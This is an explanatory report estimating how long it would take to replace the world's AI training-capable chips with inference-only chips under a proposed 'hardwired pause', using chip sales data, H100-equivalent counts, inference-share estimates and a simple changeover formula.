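# How long it would take to replace AI training hardware with inference-only chips under a hardwired pause

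## What is a hardwired pause, and why does the changeover take time?

A hardwired pause is a proposed halt to AI development in which chipmakers would stop producing the chips that companies use to create AI models, and would instead produce chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would then replace the old ones in data centers around the world. David Krueger described the idea in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (*Fortune*, November 19, 2026), drawing on a research paper written with a multidisciplinary team of 26 researchers. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI.

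The article appeared about two weeks after US midterm elections in which voters backed candidates and ballot measures opposed to data centers, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). In September, President Trump had rejected slowing AI, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

### Training and inference on the same chip

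Training means computing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, training repeats one cycle a very large number of times. The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts each next word. The chips then compare the predictions with the real text, work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

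Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), an essay on the chip market, divides inference into a stage that processes the user's whole request at once and a stage that produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Processing the request is mainly arithmetic, while producing the answer is mostly reading from memory, because for every token the chip has to fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far.

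The prediction half of a training cycle is the same calculation a model performs to answer a user, so a chip that can train a model can also run it. A chip that runs models can usually train them too, if its owner is able to program the backward half and write changed weights into memory. Owners of graphics processors (GPUs), which are mostly made by Nvidia and do most of the world's AI work, can do both.

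Training puts a much heavier load on the connections between chips than inference does. Every GPU has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so a large run links tens of thousands of GPUs into one system. Efficient inference needs only dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

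A 2026 deal suggests how easily GPUs move between training and serving users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and expected to have it within the month for its paying users. Stratechery pointed out that the same GPUs had originally done training. The hardware would also allow a move back to training, at least in a data center like Colossus 1 that already has the fast connections training needs. A data center built only to serve users might need new cabling and switches first.

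So a law that only banned training would leave the hardware for training in place. It would also be hard to enforce because, as Scher and Thiergart note, large training runs and other AI work both consist of basic arithmetic at the chip level. An operator willing to run training about 20 percent slower could probably fool an inspector who monitors only outward signs such as power draw, and a government could easily accept that slowdown.

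### The proposal and its reasons

Krueger considers a moratorium on new data centers insufficient and wants policy to target the chips themselves. A hardwired pause would end production of training-capable chips, which can efficiently train models as well as run them. These include GPUs and most of Google's TPUs. Factories would switch to making inference-only chips, and data centers would use these to replace their existing training-capable chips.

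The main argument for inference-only chips is that they could not be used for training if they were stolen or smuggled. Whoever receives a smuggled GPU can train models with it, which is why most plans for restraining AI involve tracking where chips are. A stolen inference-only chip can still only run an approved model. That may be valuable to the recipient, but the chip cannot be used to build a better model. The pause would therefore not depend on guarding each new chip for its whole working life.

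Krueger offers this as an answer to the standard objection that rivals would carry on in secret while everyone else stopped. Once production had switched, a government that wanted to cheat would have to hide a large quantity of old chips or make new ones covertly. Krueger says covert manufacture would be extremely difficult because the process is so complex, and estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. The LessWrong forum post *AI Breakout Time* also argues that production could be controlled. Only one company can make the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs around $400 million, so strict oversight of that company could be enough to control the whole production chain. The post adds that a pause would still need controls on the chips that already exist.

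The other argument is that companies and individuals could keep using approved models while nobody trained new ones. Krueger argues that such a pause need not wreck the US economy or depend on trusting China. Keeping these services running distinguishes the plan from simply shutting down the data centers, but it also causes nearly all the delay, because each service needs somewhere else to run before its old chips can be removed.

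Inference-only chips cannot train a better model, but a capable model running on them might help people work out how to train one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises this problem for agreements that leave inference running: if a model can do restricted research, somebody has to check that users are not using it for that, for instance with software that screens prompts and outputs. A hardwired pause would face the same problem, depending on which models the authorities approved. The danger is greatest while many training-capable chips are still around, because better training methods are of little use without chips to train on.

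### What counts as an inference-only chip

An inference-only chip can run approved models but cannot usefully train new ones. Only two of the three designs discussed for such chips fit this definition.

- A hardwired chip has one model's weights physically fixed in its circuits, so it can run that model and no other.
- A restricted programmable chip has general circuits, but built-in security hardware lets it run only the models that an authority has approved.
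- An inference-optimized chip runs models more cheaply than an ordinary GPU does, and nothing stops its owner from trying to train on it.

Hardwired chips give the strongest guarantee, because training changes a model's weights and software cannot change weights that are built into the wiring. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), from researchers at several Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon, describes a design that stores a language model's weights in the routing of the metal wiring above the transistors. The idea of building weights into hardware goes back to the 1980s, according to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on fixed hardware for large models, which credits the metal-wiring method with making the idea economically plausible for models of modern size. It also cautions that fixed weights remove only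 part of the work of inference, since the chip must still store and move the record of each conversation. A practical drawback is that the authorities would need a new chip if they approved a different model or found a dangerous flaw in the one they chose.

Restricted programmable chips avoid that problem, but their circuits could still train models if someone broke the lock. Scher and Thiergart sketch a version in which an international authority certifies a task as narrow as running one 70-billion-weight Llama model on one type of Nvidia server. The authority issues the exact code for that task, and the chips run nothing else. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a lock made of thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block checks for a current authorization and shuts down essential operations if it finds none, so defeating a single component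 would not be enough to break the lock. A stolen chip would become useless once its authorization ran out. The design controls only whether the chip works at all, so limiting it to particular models would require an additional restriction.

Inference-optimized chips are already on the market, but they are not the inference-only chips the proposal requires. Scher and Thiergart list products from Groq, Amazon (Inferentia) and Etched (Sohu), and warn that buyers could probably repurpose some of these chips for training without much effort. They cite a blog post whose author did so with Inferentia. Nvidia's H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, is another inference-optimized chip. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes it that way and still treats a planned export of more than 1.3 million H20s as a threat to America's lead in AI.

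The word "usefully" in the definition matters because an inference-only chip may still be able to train models. Scher and Thiergart ask for chips that are particularly inefficient at training, and expect determined owners to put substantial effort into getting around the limits. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a thief could make an inference-only chip train at 1 percent of a GPU's speed. Then 100,000 stolen chips would provide as much training capacity as 1,000 GPUs, while using the power of 100,000 chips. Whether that is safe depends on how many chips go missing and how much computing a dangerous training run needs, and that requirement tends to fall as methods improve.

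Krueger's article defines inference-only chips by their function, running approved models, so a restricted programmable chip with a good enough lock would qualify, even though the proposal's name suggests the first design. The choice of design affects the timetable, since in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the required kind of chip was one to four years away.

### Why the length of the changeover matters

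The changeover runs from the decision to replace training-capable chips until nobody needs them and operators have withdrawn them. It cannot be short, because the existing chips took several years to make and manufacturers have to build the replacements month by month, starting from almost none. In the meantime, governments have to do something with the old chips, and both of the obvious options have serious drawbacks.

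They can leave the old chips running for users and monitor how the chips are used. The pause then depends on the safeguards that inference-only chips are supposed to make unnecessary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes an agreement of this type, which Scher and others proposed in 2025. Inspectors would locate as many of the world's AI chips as they can and verify that the chips do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and no large-scale training. Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so they would miss a small secret data center.

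One fairly simple tool, which Scher and Thiergart favor, is to divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry text answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange in a big training run. They judged that engineers could have this working in under a year, but cautioned that better methods of training across distant, weakly connected chips might defeat it. Most of the other techniques they reviewed needed years of research first. Even a sound technique may fail politically. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that mutual verification can break down if states think it likely enough that a rival has evaded the monitoring, whether or not it has.

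The other option is to switch the old chips off at once. This works very well for verification, because a data center without power cannot train anything and outsiders can confirm fairly easily that the power is off. *The Closing Window* treats it as a last resort because it ends the economic benefits of inference and makes restraint much more expensive. If the new chips could handle a tenth of the current work on the day of the shutdown, nine tenths of the service would disappear, and companies would have to ration what remained by price or quota. A government that did this would also abandon the promise that people keep their existing AI, and would probably face heavy pressure to turn the old chips back on.

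Governments could take a middle course by retiring old chips only as fast as new ones take over their work. Dependence on monitoring would then shrink month by month, and users would notice little, but the supply of inference-only chips would limit the pace. If the changeover took eighteen months, governments would have to trust imperfect monitoring for about as long as a typical arms-control negotiation might run. A ten-year changeover would leave the pause dependent mainly on monitoring, rather than on the new chips, for most of the decade.

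### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for comparing the work on the old chips with the supply of new ones is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Stratechery calls this GPU the chip most used for inference. A common unit is needed because a recent GPU does several times the work of one from a few years ago. If a newer chip does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100, it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a data center with 10,000 of these chips has 25,000 H100-equivalents.

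The unit works well for chips that resemble the H100 and less well for specialized ones. Cerebras's WSE-3 chip has 44 gigabytes of built-in memory, compared with the H100's 80, but reads from it about 6,000 times as fast, by Stratechery's figures. It produces answers far faster than a GPU when the model fits into that memory, but loses much of this advantage with a larger model or a very long conversation. An inference-only chip can likewise be equivalent to many H100s on one task and few on another, whatever its rating for raw arithmetic.

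## How is the changeover time calculated?

Krueger wants the moratorium to be immediate and international, so the calculation must start on the day of the decision and cover chips worldwide. The estimate below was made independently from public sales figures, and the figures in the research paper behind the proposal should take priority over it. If governments miss as few chips as Krueger expects, the missed chips will hardly affect the timetable, though they could matter a good deal for secret training.

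### The basic formula

The changeover begins with a wait, while companies design inference-only chips and prepare to make them in volume. After that, the new chips take over the work month by month. If they arrive at a constant rate, the total time is

T = L + uS/m

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the changeover | months |
| L | Lead time, from the decision to the first volume deliveries | months |
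| S | Installed stock of training-capable computing power | H100-equivalents |
| u | Inference share, the part of the stock that is running models for users | a fraction from 0 to 1 |
| m | Installation rate, the work that new chips take over each month | H100-equivalents per month |

The formula includes the inference share because only the work done for users has to move to replacement chips. Companies can switch off their training chips on the first day without any user losing a service.

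The installation rate is the number of inference-only chips that operators install each month, multiplied by the replacement ratio k, the number of H100-equivalents of work that one new chip can take over. The factor k converts the rate from chips per month to H100-equivalents per month. Dividing the work to be moved, also measured in H100-equivalents, by this rate gives a time in months, which can be added to the lead time.

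Suppose the installed stock is 10 million H100-equivalents and 60 percent of it serves users (these figures are invented). Inference-only chips then have to take over the work of 6 million H100s. If each new chip can do the work of three H100s and operators install 100,000 a month, they replace 300,000 H100-equivalents a month and finish in 20 months. Adding a lead time of 18 months brings the changeover to 38 months. Work moves to the new chips at a constant rate once deliveries begin, so half of it has moved after 28 months. Chips twice as capable would cut the 20 months to 10 but would not shorten the lead time.

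Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing suitable chips would take one to four years. This is a rough guide to the lead time, although a finished design must still reach volume production. They also think some inference chips already on sale may be bad enough at training to qualify, for example because they can only carry out operations in an inflexible order. If so, the lead time could be shorter.

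The formula leaves out growth. Factories would probably raise their output after the first deliveries, which would shorten the changeover, and rising demand for AI would lengthen it. The formula also assumes that production of training-capable chips ends on the day of the decision. In the example, factories might instead keep making them throughout the 18 months of lead time, at 400,000 H100-equivalents a month. If operators again used 60 percent of the new capacity to serve users, the inference-only chips would have another 4.3 million H100-equivalents of work to take over, and the changeover would last about 14 months longer.

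### Why counting chips gives the wrong answer

Dividing the number of old chips by the number of new ones that arrive each month would not give a reliable changeover time, because chips differ too much in computing power. The sales table published with *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives quarterly estimates of both the number of chips sold and their computing power. By its figures, one of Google's older TPUs, the v5e, amounts to about 0.2 H100-equivalents, and an Nvidia B300 to about 2.5. If both types are equally busy, replacing 100,000 of the Nvidia chips means moving more than twelve times as much work as replacing 100,000 of the Google ones.

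Based on the same table, counting chips instead of computing power would overestimate the time needed to replace the whole stock by more than eight months. Sales in the table through September 2025 total about 19.3 million chips, which is 21 months of output at the rate of that year's third quarter. Measured in computing power, the same sales come to 16.5 million H100-equivalents, or less than 13 months of output. The two estimates differ because a chip count gives an old chip the same weight as a new one that does several times as much. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of AI chips sold per quarter rose by only about 20 percent, from 2.25 million to 2.7 million, while their combined computing power nearly tripled, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

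The mix of chips can change noticeably within a quarter. Venkat Somala and Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Shipments rose about 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because Broadcom had moved to more powerful models, raising the average TPU from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents.

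A chip count could be even less accurate for the replacement hardware, and a monthly delivery figure means little until someone measures how much work each inference-only chip does.

### Checking the scale against chip sales

S and m are both hard to estimate, but the growth of chip sales allows a rough check that needs neither, because it gives the size of the stock in months of current output. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. This figure describes new sales, but under steady growth the total stock doubles at the same pace.

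Suppose that sales have always doubled every nine months, and call today's monthly output P. Output t months ago was then P × 2^(−t/9), and adding up all the past months gives

S = P × 9/ln 2 ≈ 13P

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. It is possible to get there without calculus. Over the last nine months, output rose from half of today's rate to the full rate and averaged about 72 percent of it, so those nine months produced as much as 6.5 months would at today's rate. The nine months before that produced half as much, the nine before those a quarter as much, and so on back. The whole series adds up to twice 6.5, or 13 months.

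At its present rate of output, the industry would take about 13 months to match the total computing power of all the AI chips it has ever sold. That stock took years to build, but sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, so 60 percent of its computing power is less than a year old.

How long replacement takes then depends on relative output, f, which is the rate at which inference-only chips take over work, as a fraction of today's monthly output of training-capable computing power. With m equal to f times P, the formula becomes

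T = L + 13u/f

If f is 1, the new chips take over work as fast as today's factories add computing power, and if f is 0.1, they take it over at a tenth of that rate. The table below gives the months needed after the lead time if the new chips have to replace the entire stock (u = 1) and their output stays constant. The last column uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months (90 percent confidence interval of six to eight months), which covers 2022 to late 2025.

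| Relative output (f) | Months after lead time, sales doubling every 9 months | Months after lead time, sales doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 101 |

The times in the last column are shorter because faster growth in the past leaves a smaller stock compared with current output. But the choice between seven and nine months affects the times much less than f does. At f = 1, the chips might take longer to develop than to install, whereas at f = 0.1, replacement takes nearly eleven years, so an extra year of development would make little difference. All the times would halve if only half the stock were serving users.

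### How far off the 13 months could be

Actual sales provide a test of the 13-month figure. The 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold through September 2025 equal 12.7 months of output at the final quarter's average rate. The close match is partly luck, because output was still rising during the quarter. At the higher rate reached by the end of the quarter, the stock equals about 11 months of output. A figure somewhat below 13 is expected, since sales had grown faster in earlier years.

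Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the table, draws on company earnings, chip prices, analysts' estimates and media reports, so every entry is uncertain. But many of the errors cancel out in this calculation. If Epoch AI had always overestimated every company's sales by 10 percent, both the stock and the monthly output would be 10 percent too high, and the number of months would stay the same. The database also lacks several manufacturers' sales from before 2024. The recorded sales from 2022 and 2023 make up less than a tenth of the total, so even fairly large gaps there would change the result only slightly.

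The check counts every chip ever sold as still working, so its result of 13 months is slightly too high. Sales have doubled every nine months, or four times in three years, so chips more than three years old account for only a sixteenth of all the computing power sold. If operators had already scrapped all of them, the figure would fall to about 12 months.

The assumption of steady growth can be wrong in either direction. According to Epoch AI, sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This faster growth means there are fewer old chips than the check assumes, but accounting for it shortens the 13 months by only about half a month.

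A recent slowdown would matter more, and would make 13 months too low. If output had stayed flat for the last six months, the stock would have grown by six months' worth of chips with no rise in monthly output, and the estimate would be 19 months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in July. If Rubin sales bring growth back to its earlier pace, the estimate should fall back towards 13 months.

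Chips also take time to get from the seller into a working data center. Epoch AI put total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those would have been running. Replacing only the running chips would take about 10 months instead of 13, provided that chips still waiting for installation on the day of the decision never go into service. The inference-only chips would presumably take three months to install as well, which roughly cancels out the time saved at f = 1. At f = 0.1, having fewer chips to replace saves far more than three months, so replacement takes about 106 months instead of 130.

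Another difficulty is that the 13 months refer to raw computing power, while the changeover has to move inference work, and the two have grown at different speeds. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold. His estimate uses a new index of how well each chip runs models, which Epoch AI built because inference performance can improve much more from one chip to the next than raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

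If inference capacity had always grown 4.6-fold a year, the whole stock would equal only about eight months of current output, because the newest chips would provide a larger share of that capacity. A single year of data is not enough to establish that growth was always this fast. Eight months would also be realistic only if the inference-only chips produced each month could serve as many users as the newest GPUs they replaced on the production line, which would require more than matching those GPUs in arithmetic.

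## How much existing computing work would have to be moved?

By early December 2026, chipmakers had sold about 50 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, of which roughly 40 million were probably running. If half of the running capacity serves users, inference-only chips would have to take over about 20 million H100-equivalents of work. The true figure could be half or twice that, partly because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips between training and inference.

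### The installed stock

Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is almost a year old, and the stock has more than doubled since. According to Epoch AI's sales table, the stock was about 12.6 million in mid-2025. Li found that it grew 2.6-fold over the following year, so it must have reached about 33 million by mid-2026. If sales since then have stayed 2.5 times as high as a year earlier, the growth rate that Juniewicz and You estimate, they have added another 17 million, bringing the total to 50 million.

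If installation again takes three months, about 40 million of these H100-equivalents would be running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles the servers, so the delay could be longer for some chips. Both totals are calculated from Epoch AI's figures, but Epoch AI has published neither.

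A count of large sites gives a somewhat higher estimate of the world total. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centers represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million, compared with about 35 million sold by that month based on the growth figures above. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction. If the 27 percent covers only sites already in operation, the world total would be lower than 44 million.

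Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. This total adds little independent support, since the report's growth rate and its figure for Nvidia's share match Epoch AI's, which suggests that it probably relies on the same data.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's part of these totals from the company's revenue, which included $111 billion from computing products between February and October 2025. It divides the revenue among chip models using their prices and Nvidia's remarks to investors, then converts each model into H100-equivalents using the peak number of 8-bit operations in its specifications.

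Nvidia's own shipment figures fit the result well. Through October 2025, it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs. Counting each Hopper as one H100-equivalent and each Blackwell as 2.5 gives 11.5 million H100-equivalents. That is close to two thirds of the 16.5 million that all manufacturers had sold by the end of September, which is about the share Epoch AI assigns to Nvidia.

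The other manufacturers disclose less, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend above and below the central figure by a factor of about 1.5. The total should be more reliable than its parts, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. An error that affects every estimate at once, such as a wrong growth rate for 2026, would not cancel out in this way.

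### Who makes and owns the chips

Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the new computing power and Google most of the rest. The shares in the table are calculated from Voronoi's graphic *Ranked*, which gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents.

| Chip designer | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
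| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia's share of the whole stock is much the same. Its chips provided over 66 percent of the computing power in use at the end of 2025 but made up only about half of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Most of Nvidia's computing power comes from recent models. Early in 2025 the Hopper generation alone provided 77 percent of it, and Blackwell has since overtaken Hopper if the shipment figures above are right.

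Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the most. A changeover would therefore happen mostly in these companies' data centers, which should make it easier to organize than one spread over thousands of small owners.

However, chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's ownership figures list the cloud companies as the owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's chips.

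Most AI computing happened outside the best-known laboratories. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google also uses it to write summaries for search results. Cloud companies rent chips to many smaller customers. Epoch AI finds it quite unclear whether cloud rental, the companies' own laboratories or their products use the most. A plan that replaced only the chips used for chatbots would leave out a large part of this computing.

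### China's share

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Their figures come from an Epoch AI database that uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead added up the performance of known large systems and found about 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China.

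Counting by owner gives a lower figure for China. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a *New York Times* report that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. The 2025 figure is about 6 percent of the 20 million sold by then.

Smuggling probably explains much of the gap. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese ownership, but separately estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate to the 1.16 million raises China's share to 9 percent, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. The evidence is patchy. It includes interviews, sale contracts and photographs from the Chinese market, and some chips may appear in records of both diverted shipments and resale.

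China's largest sites are also much smaller than America's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Part of the reason is that Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei in the last quarter of 2025.

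Errors in estimating how many chips China has would make little difference to how long a worldwide changeover takes. The global total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody, so finding more of them in China would change where work has to be moved but not how much. If China's share is 10 percent and it uses its chips much as other countries do, it accounts for about 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents of work. China would still need a supply of replacement chips that it trusted, and it might not accept American ones.

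### How many chips have already gone out of service

Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from its sales totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact lifespan is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

There is better evidence on how long developers use a chip to train their largest models. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips can still serve users after developers move their largest training runs to newer ones, so their working lives may be considerably longer. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so its chips stay in use for several years while new ones arrive, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

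Retirement hardly affects the estimate even if these lifetimes are wrong, because recorded sales from 2022 and 2023 make up only about 3 percent of the 50 million sold by now. Failures among newer chips could matter slightly more. With steady doubling every nine months, the average H100-equivalent in the stock is only 13 months old. If 5 percent of chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody repaired or replaced them, about 5 percent of the stock would be broken. Failures and retirements together might then reduce the running stock from 40 million to about 37 million, a smaller change than the uncertainty about sales.

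The same figures imply that the industry has little experience replacing AI chips at scale. Data centers have grown mainly by adding new chips rather than replacing old ones. Even if operators had replaced every AI chip they bought before 2024, those chips would have amounted to only a few percent of today's computing power. A changeover would require operators to replace about half of today's computing power with new hardware and withdraw the rest.

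### Chips that are hard to classify

Epoch AI's total covers only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so it excludes gaming GPUs. Many of these GPUs can train small models, and some people use them to run models at home. This estimate leaves them out of the work to be moved because games do not need inference-only chips, and home users could keep their cards unless governments decided to collect them. An assessment of how much training capacity would survive a pause should include them.

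Older data-center GPUs are also partly missing, because the sales record for Nvidia begins in 2022. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was the main AI chip before the H100 and has about a third of its computing power. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* tracked 41,208 A100s in large installations, compared with 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs. The survey covers only a fraction of the market (Nvidia has shipped millions of Hoppers), so both counts are far too low. But if their ratio is roughly right, the A100s add only about 3 percent to the computing power of the Hoppers. They add a smaller percentage to the total stock, which now consists largely of newer chips.

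Epoch AI's total includes some chips designed for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, which at least one user has adapted for training. If the authorities decided that Inferentia was bad enough at training to stay, the work on it would not have to move. That decision would have little effect, because all of Amazon's AI chips made up only 5 percent of new computing power at the end of 2025. The total leaves out custom chips from Meta and Microsoft, but those companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

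Recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, would be harder to move. Serving recommendations is inference, but operators also regularly retrain the systems on new material, which inference-only chips could not do. Governments would have to either exempt these systems and leave some training-capable chips in place, or let the recommendations become outdated. An exemption would reduce the number of chips to replace, but the remaining training-capable chips would still have to be monitored.

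### The inference share

The most specific figures for inference's share of AI computing come from the consulting firm Deloitte, as quoted by Normal Computing, a company that designs AI chips. Deloitte put the share at one third in 2023 and half in 2025, and projected two thirds for 2026. Normal Computing quotes these figures to argue that inference needs new hardware, which it hopes to sell. Growing use of AI makes an increase believable, but the neat fractions look more like rough estimates than measurements.

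The explorer described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers AI chip use at five leading developers and combines their research, training and inference in one figure, so it doesn't settle how much computing work would have to be moved.

Those usage estimates do make a very low inference share look unlikely. If only a third of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had served users, research and training would have used the other 10.7 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million between them, so even if they had served no users, other organizations would have had to use at least 6.7 million of their 12 million for research and training. If the three laboratories had devoted half of their chips to users, the others would have needed 8.7 million, nearly three quarters of their total. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers do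 train on a large scale, but the chips outside the three laboratories also had to run Google's and Meta's products and other cloud customers' public services.

Reinforcement learning could instead lower the estimate. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts involves the same calculation as answering a user, and it can take up much of the computing. But a pause would end this training, so none of that work would have to be moved.

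A survey that sorted work by type of calculation would overstate how much work replacement chips must take over, because it would count running models to develop new ones as inference. If a developer spent 70 percent of its computing on running models, including 20 percent of the total on reinforcement learning attempts (both figures are invented), the survey would count 70 percent as inference, but replacement chips would need to take over only 50 percent. The same correction applies when developers run models to write training data or to test unfinished models. It is unclear how Deloitte counted such work.

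Demand also varies over the day. Companies need enough chips for their busiest hours and may use some of them for training at night, so average demand over 24 hours would understate the replacement capacity needed to avoid shortages at the busiest times.

One half is a reasonable central value for u. It matches Deloitte's figure for 2025, and choosing a value below the 2026 forecast allows for reinforcement learning and similar work. The evidence is too thin to rule out one third or two thirds.

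### Low, central and high estimates

| Case | Running stock (S) | Inference share (u) | Work to move (uS) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 million | 1/3 | 10 million | Chips take six months to enter service, and most computing goes to research and training |
| Central | 40 million | 1/2 | 20 million | Chips take three months to enter service, and inference for users has the share Deloitte gave for 2025 |
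| High | 60 million | 2/3 | 40 million | Every chip sold goes into service, actual sales are 20 percent above the estimate, and Deloitte's forecast for 2026 is right |

S and uS are in H100-equivalents. The low and high cases each require the central estimates of the stock and the inference share to be wrong in the same direction, so the true value is probably closer to the central case. It could still exceed the high case, because the inference share could be above two thirds if chatbots and other AI services have grown faster than Deloitte expected.

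Part of the difference would depend on whether governments let companies keep installing chips after the decision. About 10 million H100-equivalents were probably awaiting installation in early December. If companies could install those chips and used half of them to serve users, the central figure would rise from 20 million to 25 million.

Twenty million H100-equivalents is a little over five months of current output, based on estimated sales of about 3.8 million a month. The formula in the previous section gives six and a half months for the same inference share because its 13 months of output include chips that have not yet been installed.

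## How much of a GPU's work can an inference-only chip take over?

One inference-only chip could probably take over the work of about 2.5 to 3 H100-equivalents (the replacement ratio, k). This estimate is fairly reliable for a programmable chip with a lock, which would resemble the GPUs already in use. For a hardwired chip that holds part of a large model, k could be anywhere from 1 to 10, because the performance figures for large models come from a simulation.

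If each inference-only chip took over the work of three H100s (a k of 3), operators would need about 7 million chips to cover the central estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has built a hardwired chip with an advertised speed for a single user 48 times that of an Nvidia B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If speed for one user were the right measure, each chip would replace about 120 H100s, and fewer than 200,000 chips would be enough.

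### Why peak arithmetic is a poor guide

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but inference often runs far below that peak because memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) limits it.

An H100 running a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in one byte, has to read all 8 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. It also has to perform about 16 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 2.4 milliseconds. At the chip's peak rate, the arithmetic takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle nearly all the time, and doubling their number would barely speed up token production.

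How Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a chip designed to produce tokens quickly, compares with an H100 depends heavily on the measure. By Nvidia's specifications, it has about 0.6 times the H100's peak arithmetic speed. It reads its built-in memory about 45 times as fast, but that memory holds only 500 megabytes, against the H100's 80 gigabytes. None of these three ratios is k, which depends on how much work the chip completes on a real service.

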